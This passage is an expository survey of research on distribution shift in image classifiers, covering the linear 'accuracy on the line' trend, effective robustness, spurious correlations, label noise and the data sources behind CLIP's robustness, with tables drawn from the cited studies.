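Chance can't explain the drop, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about a point. Overfitting to the old test set is also unlikely, because it should have hurt the later, more heavily tuned models most, but a slope above 1 means that the better models lost less. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. People do about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, so "harder" here means harder for classifiers. Despite the careful attempt to avoid any distribution shift, the shift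 lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this regularity extends by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and transformers. The shifts included re-collected test sets, changes from one benchmark to another with the same classes, artificial fog and noise, satellite images from later years, and photographs from new wildlife cameras.

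A straight line in percentages can't hold over the whole range, because the ImageNet formula gives a negative accuracy for any model below 18%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes with the *probit* function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, and stretches the ends of the scale without limit. The relation then becomes

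$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + b.$$

The models that Recht and colleagues list show this effect. The last column below uses a probit line through only two of them, AlexNet and ResNet-152, with $s = 0.955$ and $b = -0.307$.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Straight line predicts | Probit line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% |
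| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.6% |

Across 219 ImageNet models, the probit line closely fit accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($R^2 = 0.996$). The fit was nearly as good for fog on CIFAR-10 (0.990) and for the later satellite images (0.984). It was looser for the wildlife camera images, at 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularization, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

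The theory of domain adaptation does not predict this. Its bounds limit how far target accuracy can stray from source accuracy, but allow any pattern within the limits. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The new domain multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Substituting these values gives

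$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and every linear classifier falls close to one line. This is only a sketch of a mechanism. It predicts that a model with 50% accuracy stays at 50% after the shift, but on the ImageNet line such a model falls to 38%.

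The sketch assumes that $\Delta$ is unrelated to the classifier, which helps explain the exceptions. An attacker chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the classifier, and adversarial accuracy does not follow the line. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost no adversarial accuracy, whatever their in-distribution accuracy. Pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$, so a pretrained model can lie above the line, as zero-shot CLIP does. The sketch also assumes that the covariance of the noise keeps its shape under the shift. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

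Camelyon17 is the exception that matters to the manufacturer. Among detectors with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Miller and colleagues suspect the spread arises because patches from the same slide are so alike that the test set is effectively much smaller than it looks. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, building the test set from altered copies of a few images did widen the spread. For tumour slides, then, accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

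### Effective robustness

Where the line does hold, it separates two ways of doing well on a new domain. One is to be more accurate in general, and the other is to lose less than other models of the same accuracy. *Effective robustness*, a measure that Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori and colleagues, captures only the latter:

$$\text{effective robustness}(h) = \text{acc}_T(h) - L(\text{acc}_S(h)),$$

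where $L(a)$ is the target accuracy that the fitted line gives for source accuracy $a$. The table below applies the probit line for ImageNetV2 to PNASNet and to two invented models.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% | −0.4 points |
| Model B | 78.3% | 72.2% | 67.0% | +5.2 points |
| PNASNet half the time, a random guess otherwise | 41.5% | 36.2% | 30.4% | +5.7 points |

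PNASNet and model B are equally useful on the new images, but only B needs a special explanation. The last model illustrates a problem that Miller and colleagues point out. Mixing random answers into a good classifier's output makes it less accurate but lifts it above the curve, so they recommend reporting both accuracies.

Few methods raise a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on the original distribution predicts. Earlier studies that Miller and colleagues cite found that adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust optimization did not do so on ImageNetV2, the satellite images or ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints.

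### ImageNet accuracy and transfer

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy are better starting points for transfer learning. They compared 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, on 12 datasets covering subjects such as food, flowers, textures and aircraft. They converted accuracies to log odds and averaged them over the datasets.

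| How the network reached the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.96 |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch | 0.55 |

Kornblith and colleagues found the 0.99 correlation in 16 networks that they had all trained in the same way. When they instead used versions published by other researchers, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices. Two were *label smoothing*, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class, and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. The other two were an extra classifier attached partway through the network and the absence of a scale parameter in the normalization layers.

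Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they reduced transfer accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss, presumably because it can rebuild the features. A small gain on ImageNet could therefore mislead a laboratory that has only a few dozen labels and might prefer to keep the encoder frozen.

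Pretraining on ImageNet added little accuracy on tasks with fine distinctions. Inception v4, for example, reached 92.7% on car models when trained from scratch and 93.3% when fine-tuned from ImageNet. For aircraft, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. Networks that were better on ImageNet still did better on both tasks, so the benefit of a better architecture carried over even where the learned features added almost nothing.

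### Robustness after transfer

A model that transfers well is not necessarily robust after it is adapted to a new task. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, related the transfer performance of image networks to their robustness. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) note in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that the earlier study measured robustness on the original task, not under shifts that occur after transfer. Such shifts matter to someone who fine-tunes a network to grade tumours at one hospital and wants to know how well it will work at another.

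Wenzel and colleagues tested that. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, and tested each on domains with the same classes as the one it had learned from. Their 36 datasets gave 172 pairs of domains. They observed four patterns:

- On some pairs, the two accuracies rose together, as on the line.
- On others, models with almost the same in-distribution accuracy, usually near 100%, differed widely on the new domain.
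- Sometimes every model failed on the new domain, however good it was on the old one.
- In the remaining cases, there was no clear relation.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw a trend in which out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Among the measures they tried on source data, which included calibration, adversarial accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. The other measures added little once in-distribution accuracy was accounted for. Accuracy on an additional held-out domain was an even better predictor. They conclude that maximizing in-distribution accuracy remains a good strategy.

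They also looked for a few underlying factors that would explain all their measurements. One factor covered accuracy on source data, artificially corrupted data and adversarial inputs, but accuracy on real new domains needed a separate factor. Tests with artificial noise or attacks may therefore add little information beyond in-distribution accuracy and miss much of what makes a new domain difficult.

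### Shifts that leave a spurious feature useful

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accurate models also appear robust because of the benchmarks, not because spurious correlations matter less than the previous section suggested. They derive conditions under which a shift can be used to test reliably whether a model relies on spurious features. They show that such a shift should not produce a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but most popular benchmarks do produce one.

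In Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that relies on colour is 85% accurate on the training data, while one that relies on the digit is 75% accurate. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in a new domain, the colour classifier is still more accurate, at 80% to 75%, and would rank higher on a benchmark built from that domain. If colour matches 70% of the time, the digit classifier is more accurate, and at 10% the colour classifier is only 10% accurate. The spurious correlation between colour and label has changed in all three domains, but the classifier that relies on it scores lower than the digit classifier only in the last two.

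The example also shows why a classifier that is robust at one severity of shift may not be robust at another. A manufacturer that tested both classifiers only on the mild shift would pick the one that fails badly on the severe shift.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube would score well at any hospital whose archive contains treated patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

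Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This filter is useful but not sufficient, because a benchmark can lack a line for other reasons. On Camelyon17 the scatter may partly reflect a few distinctive slides, and on noisy CIFAR-10 images it seems to come from the covariance of the noise.

### Reversals hidden in an average

A benchmark can lie on the line as a whole while part of it behaves in the opposite way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded in a matrix $Z$ which model classified which target example correctly. They then looked for a subset of $k$ examples, marked by a vector $z$ of zeros and ones, on which accuracy falls as source accuracy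 rises:

$$\min_{z}\ \operatorname{corr}\!\big(\text{acc}_S,\ Zz/k\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum_j z_j = k.$$

In practice they let the entries of $z$ vary between 0 and 1, used gradient descent, and measured accuracies on the probit scale. They used one set of models to choose the examples and another to measure the correlation. The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

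| Target data | All examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches, after training on other image styles | 3,929 | 250 |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the whole set and −0.60 for the 55,000 chosen images. It stayed positive for random subsets and was near zero for the most frequently misclassified examples, so the method does more than collect difficult or mislabelled images. The negative correlation on the X-rays was weaker, but still present, when the models used for choosing and for testing came from different architecture families.

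The contents of the subsets are harder to describe. In the wildlife camera data, the selected pictures included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out resembled the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight. In the X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was only slightly more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%. No similar description exists for the tumour patches, so a hospital could not use this result to decide which patients need a second opinion.

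Better models have higher overall accuracy, so one that loses a point on 77% of the X-rays must gain more than 3.3 points on the other 23%. Whether to choose such a model depends on whether average or worst-case error matters more, and that question can't be answered by collecting more data on the same models.

### When noisy labels reverse the line

Models with higher source accuracy can also have lower accuracy across a whole target domain. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining wrong labels with *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has to use something other than the real signal to single out the mislabelled examples, so it puts small weights on many nuisance features. These weights do little harm on the source, but their effects can add up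 when a shift moves the features.

For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage. Suppose the classifier uses $n$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift pushes them against those weights by an average of $g$, with random variation $\sigma$. Let $C$ be the highest score that the classifier gives any positive input. If $C \le \tau g n$, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least

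$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau g - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With every weight at 0.1, $g = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the bound is 34% for 30 nuisance features, 89% for 50 and 99.97% for 100. More training data can make this worse because it adds more wrong labels for the model to memorize. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

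Experiments support this. On Colored MNIST, the two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were spuriously correlated. With clean labels, the two accuracies again rose together. With label noise at a probability of 0.5, one fell as the other rose among networks that fitted every training label. Among networks that were stopped early or more strongly regularized, the relation was still positive but weaker.

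Noise at that level is extreme, and people training a model can avoid fitting all of it. The result is more useful as a counterexample, because it shows that the direction of the line depends on how the models were trained, not only on whether there is a spurious correlation or a large dataset.

### Which shifts are typical

Defenders of the linear trend between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can answer that it appears on shifts nobody designed to produce it, such as new satellite images, new cameras and re-collected photographs. If most deployed classifiers face shifts like these, choosing the more accurate model is usually right. A benchmark that reverses the trend may be a good test for spurious features but unrepresentative of the shifts classifiers usually face. On this view, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, a correlation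 that keeps helping on the target data is not spurious.

That definition works on average but badly for patients without a chest tube. The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Miller and colleagues use "line" for fits with an $R^2$ above 0.9 in most cases, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 (an $R^2$ of 0.09) as accuracy on the line.

More evidence could settle the remaining questions. Researchers would need to choose a sample of real deployments before anyone had seen how the models perform, and then count how often the line rises, vanishes or falls. Within one deployment, they could alter the suspected feature, for example by digitally removing chest tubes, and check whether the more accurate models lose more accuracy. They could also name the vulnerable groups in advance, rather than searching for them among the errors, and test them at a new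 hospital. A line that rose within every such group would be strong evidence against the hidden-failure reading.

### Predicting accuracy without target labels

A hospital with unlabelled slides might try to predict a detector's accuracy directly. One method, *average thresholded confidence*, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. If a detector is right on 90% of source patches, the threshold is set so that 90% of them lie above it. If only 70% of the new hospital's patches lie above that threshold, the predicted accuracy there is 70%. Another method uses agreement between models' predictions, which often has its own linear relationship between source and new data.

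*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 target datasets. It scored how well each method ranked the models, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. The last column shows how many methods scored above 0.7.

| Target data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
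| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 of 10 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

The methods do well on several shifts where "accuracy on the line" holds, but badly on Camelyon17 and on groups that break a spurious correlation. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes these failures. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may be confident that a blond man isn't blond, so the error can't be detected from its confidence. They found no such failure on groups defined only by image class, which had no strong spurious correlation.

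One method ranks models by whether their predictions stay the same when an image changes slightly. Its rankings of ImageNet models got worse as artificial corruption increased through five levels. But several methods worked on NICO++, a dataset with large changes in background, so the size of a shift does not by itself determine whether these methods work.

### Correlation across models and cause

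These comparisons describe how existing models vary, but none shows that making a particular model more accurate will make it transfer better or lose less accuracy under shift. Researchers designed most of the networks to do well on ImageNet, and improvements in size, architecture or training could raise several scores at once.

Miller and colleagues came closer to an experiment by varying only the amount of training data. Both accuracies moved along the line, so more source data helped on the target for those shifts. But other changes broke the pattern. Label smoothing and related choices slightly raised ImageNet accuracy but damaged the frozen features. On the wildlife photographs, changing the strength of the penalty on large weights during fine-tuning altered the relation between accuracy on old and new cameras. Training until the network had memorized noisy labels reversed it.

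Models above the line are just as hard to interpret. Zero-shot CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in its training images, its use of captions, its loss and its size. Finding out which of these differences puts it above the line requires training models that differ in only one of these ways.

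## Controlled experiments: how much robustness comes from the pretraining data

Zero-shot CLIP is the best-known model that lies above the line. In 2021 Radford and colleagues tested it on seven image datasets that share classes with ImageNet but look different, including sketches, artworks, video frames and photographs from odd angles. ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet network, makes five times as many mistakes on such data as on ImageNet. The best zero-shot CLIP model matched ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNet but lost far less accuracy on the other datasets. CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

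Zero-shot CLIP may be more robust than ResNet-101 because it never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it couldn't learn correlations that hold only in ImageNet. Fitting a linear classifier on CLIP's features to those labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. But the models' other differences, including their loss functions and training images, could matter too. A manufacturer of tumour detectors could easily copy CLIP's loss function, but if the robustness comes from the images, it would need to find suitable training data.

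### Five possible causes

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the source of those images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-text pairs together.

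"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions using images that had both a caption and a class label. It traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their titles, tags and descriptions, 94% of which mention the class. It then trained one model on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most shifts, the two models fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy under shift to ImageNet accuracy, far below the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million captions, improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

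They also ran the reverse test, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They used YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and started from an encoder trained on the images alone to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned an ordinary classifier on those. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

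The remaining explanations did no better. Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Contrastive training on ImageNet's own images gave little or no effective robustness. For training-set size, Fang and colleagues rely on earlier studies, in which training on random subsets moved models along the line but not off it. This leaves the source of the images as the remaining explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that zero-shot models trained on large web datasets are robust to ImageNet shifts, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet images are not.

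Part of the effect may also come from using ImageNet accuracy as the baseline. A model trained on web images has learned things that an ImageNet test does not measure, so its ImageNet accuracy understates how well it should do on, say, artworks. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore predicts accuracy under shift from accuracy on several in-distribution test sets, chosen to cover the training data of all the models compared. The prediction is then a plane instead of a line. It is usually closer to zero-shot CLIP's actual accuracy than a prediction from ImageNet accuracy alone, so less of that accuracy has to be explained by special robustness.

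### Mixing data sources

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution. If diversity were enough, training on a mixture of two sources should produce a more robust model than training on either alone. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with CLIP models trained on six sources: Flickr photographs, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two collections from the wider web.

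No pretraining source was best on every shift. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and Reddit images gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. On ImageNetV2, which imitates the original dataset, all six sources followed the same line.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a dataset of captioned images from across the web. The line for this mixture lay between the lines for 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same intermediate line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave a combined model on the mixture's line.

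Adding a second pretraining source reduces any advantage the first had on a given shift, although more data can still raise accuracy along the same trend line. This is easier to explain if each source helps with the shifts whose images it resembles than if diversity improves robustness in general.

The content of the pretraining data also affects which features a model uses. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared CLIP variants and found that those trained on curated data relied less on image backgrounds. Larger models generally scored higher on altered images, but size alone did not guarantee robustness.

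### Removing the images closest to the test

If CLIP does well because its training images resemble the test images, it may have trained on the test images themselves or on near-copies. Radford and colleagues had checked 35 datasets for duplicates. The median overlap was 2.2%, and overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But this check doesn't rule out an effect from similar images that aren't duplicates, which can also help.

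Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their CLIP features, which is 1 when the features point in the same direction. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

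Unusual sketches may also just be harder, so this correlation doesn't settle the matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues went on to change the training data. For every test sketch $t$, they removed each LAION image $x$ that was closer to it than any ImageNet training image:

$$\text{sim}(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} \text{sim}(t,z).$$

To make LAION no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was, one experiment removed 8.3 million of its roughly 200 million images. When CLIP was retrained from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the closest images accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

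The rule removes a drawing of a dog only if it closely resembles a test image. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out, drawings of other animals and objects stayed in the training set. This makes the result weaker evidence for general robustness than it appears.

### Removing every drawing

Several of the same researchers closed that gap a year later with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024), which aimed to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as *natural* (photographs and other images with fine texture), *renditions* (drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous. They then trained domain classifiers on these labels, tuned for 98% precision on the first two categories. They kept the 57 million images classified as natural and the 16 million classified as renditions, and discarded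 the rest. They also removed images from the wrong domain from the test sets.

The classifiers showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training set that remained after the earlier study pruned it for all its test sets. A model trained on this set had not seen the drawings most like the test images, but it had still seen millions of others.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

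| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random sample of the web. The drop in accuracy was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains.

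Some of the results are slightly more favorable to CLIP. The model trained only on natural images was as robust as full CLIP on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of photographs that an ordinary network had misclassified, so CLIP's advantage on shifts between kinds of photograph did not depend on renditions. It may still depend on having seen similar photographs, since web photographs of objects from odd angles were not removed from the training data. Photographs also helped somewhat with drawings, as a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

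The 17.8% could be too high as an estimate for a model that has never seen a drawing, because at 98% precision, about a million of the 57 million images might not be purely natural.

### New combinations of class and style

Removing the most similar drawings from the pretraining data hardly mattered in one experiment, but removing all drawings mattered a great deal in the other. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, help explain how both results can be true. They trained CLIP on photographs of every class and varied which other styles it saw, and which classes in those styles, while keeping dataset sizes comparable. They always tested it on sketches of the same classes.

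| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of things that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

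Training on photographs and other styles, including sketches of the test classes, improves performance by 24.8 points over training on photographs alone. Adding the other styles without any sketches gives 43% of that gain, and including sketches of unrelated things raises this to 70%. A CLIP model can therefore combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from drawings of other things. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this is why the earlier pruning hurt performance so little.

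Adding sketches unexpectedly made the model slightly worse (third row), probably because it learns to associate sketches with the classes it has seen sketched and then picks one of those classes for every sketch. Replacing the added sketches with sketches of things outside the list of answers removes that shortcut, and accuracy rises to 36.9%.

Combination fails altogether on Quickdraw, a collection of crude doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes scored 50.7% on those classes and 1.7% on classes it had not seen as doodles. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions naming the style might teach the model to represent doodles separately from other images. Removing the style from the captions moved the final features of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was 0.7%. They also found that doodles of a class shared fewer important neurons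 with other images of that class than those images shared with one another. The network seems to have learned to process doodles separately, which doesn't help it recognize a class it has never seen as a doodle.

Kempf and colleagues' results also qualify the finding about captions. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was always more robust than they were. Kempf and colleagues think richer captions may explain the difference. Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet data consisted mostly of photographs, so their comparison could have missed a benefit that appears only when the data contain several styles.

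### How well pretraining matched each image to its label

Researchers who work on domain generalization now often start from CLIP, fine-tune it on the source domains and test it on a held-out domain of DomainBed. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how much of the resulting accuracy was already there before fine-tuning. For an image $I$ and a caption $T$ that names its correct class, they computed an *alignment score* from the features $f(I)$ and $g(T)$ of the pretrained model:

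$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}.$$

This score is the cosine similarity that CLIP's training increases for matching image-text pairs, so a high score means that pretraining had already matched the image to its label. The *alignment hypothesis* is that accuracy after fine-tuning will be high only where this score was high beforehand.

They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and images that scored above 0.40, which often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21 into DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") and DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining"). They chose that threshold by eye, where accuracy began to climb on a plot, and call the choice somewhat subjective.

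| Model | Well matched (IP) | Poorly matched (OOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM fine-tuning on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, one of the strongest recent methods, fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones. It did well on the images that pretraining had matched but much worse on the others, where it was no better than a combination of two older methods, which scored 57.2%.

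Part of this pattern is expected because zero-shot CLIP picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, so images with a low similarity to the correct class will include many of its mistakes. More informatively, the pattern persists after fine-tuning on labelled source data. The poorly matched images are also harder in general, since even the model trained on the target scores 15 points lower on them. The gap to that model is therefore a fairer measure. For CLIPood, it grows from 6.3 points on well-matched images to 18.7 on poorly matched ones.

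Most of that gap comes from one of the five datasets, the wildlife camera images, where CLIPood trails by 30 points on well-matched images and 63 on poorly matched ones. On the other four, the average gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points, respectively. The effect remains, but it varies more across datasets than the overall averages show.

The score also doesn't fully justify the labels "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". A small car in a street scene may score low even if the pretraining data contained many such scenes. Teterwak and colleagues found that objects in low-scoring images tended to be smaller, except in the wildlife pictures. They also found that a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much less well than the alignment score did. Having similar images in the pretraining data is evidently not enough if the model did not learn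 to connect them with the right words.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and scored 33 datasets by how far their images and class names were from ImageNet's. Performance after fine-tuning correlated more strongly with the distance between class names (−0.61) than with the distance between images (−0.10). The two distances combined had the strongest correlation, at −0.76.

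Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget a benchmark's styles by training its encoder until a domain classifier could not distinguish the benchmark's images from random noise. The resulting model was 45.5% accurate on sketches, compared with 57.2% for a model given the same extra training without the forgetting. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the procedure is only a rough substitute for retraining without those images.

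### General robustness or familiar domains

These results may mean that pretraining on web data produces features that work in new domains generally, or that the web data includes domains the model would otherwise not have seen in training.

Radford and colleagues leaned towards the second reading in the original paper. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, worse than logistic regression on raw pixels, and they found almost no similar images when they searched the pretraining data. They wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they called naive. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models to shifts other than natural ones.

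Newer vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures, show a similar dependence. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested models in which both parts had already learned a concept, such as a zebra, but the image-text pairs used to connect them contained no example of it. In every case, the combined models failed to detect the held-out concepts. The image encoder had been trained on images alone, so the result may not carry over to models built on CLIP, whose encoder has already learned from captions. Better pretraining seems to help with some hard natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that SigLIP2, a more recent relative of CLIP, was consistently more robust on cluttered and altered scenes.

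The second reading explains most of CLIP's success on drawings, but not all of it. Kempf and colleagues' model gained 10.6 points on sketches without training on any. The frozen encoder that did so well on slides from an unseen hospital was pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, not on tissue images. Pretraining seems to help in a new domain to the extent that the domain shares usable features with the pretraining data, which happens most easily when the pretraining data includes images in the same style.

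*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) concludes that pretraining can help when a classifier must extrapolate beyond its training inputs, but not when failures come from biases in the training set. For example, an encoder pretrained on many stains may handle a new one, but a cancer detector built on it can still learn a spurious correlation between stain and cancer from its labelled slides.

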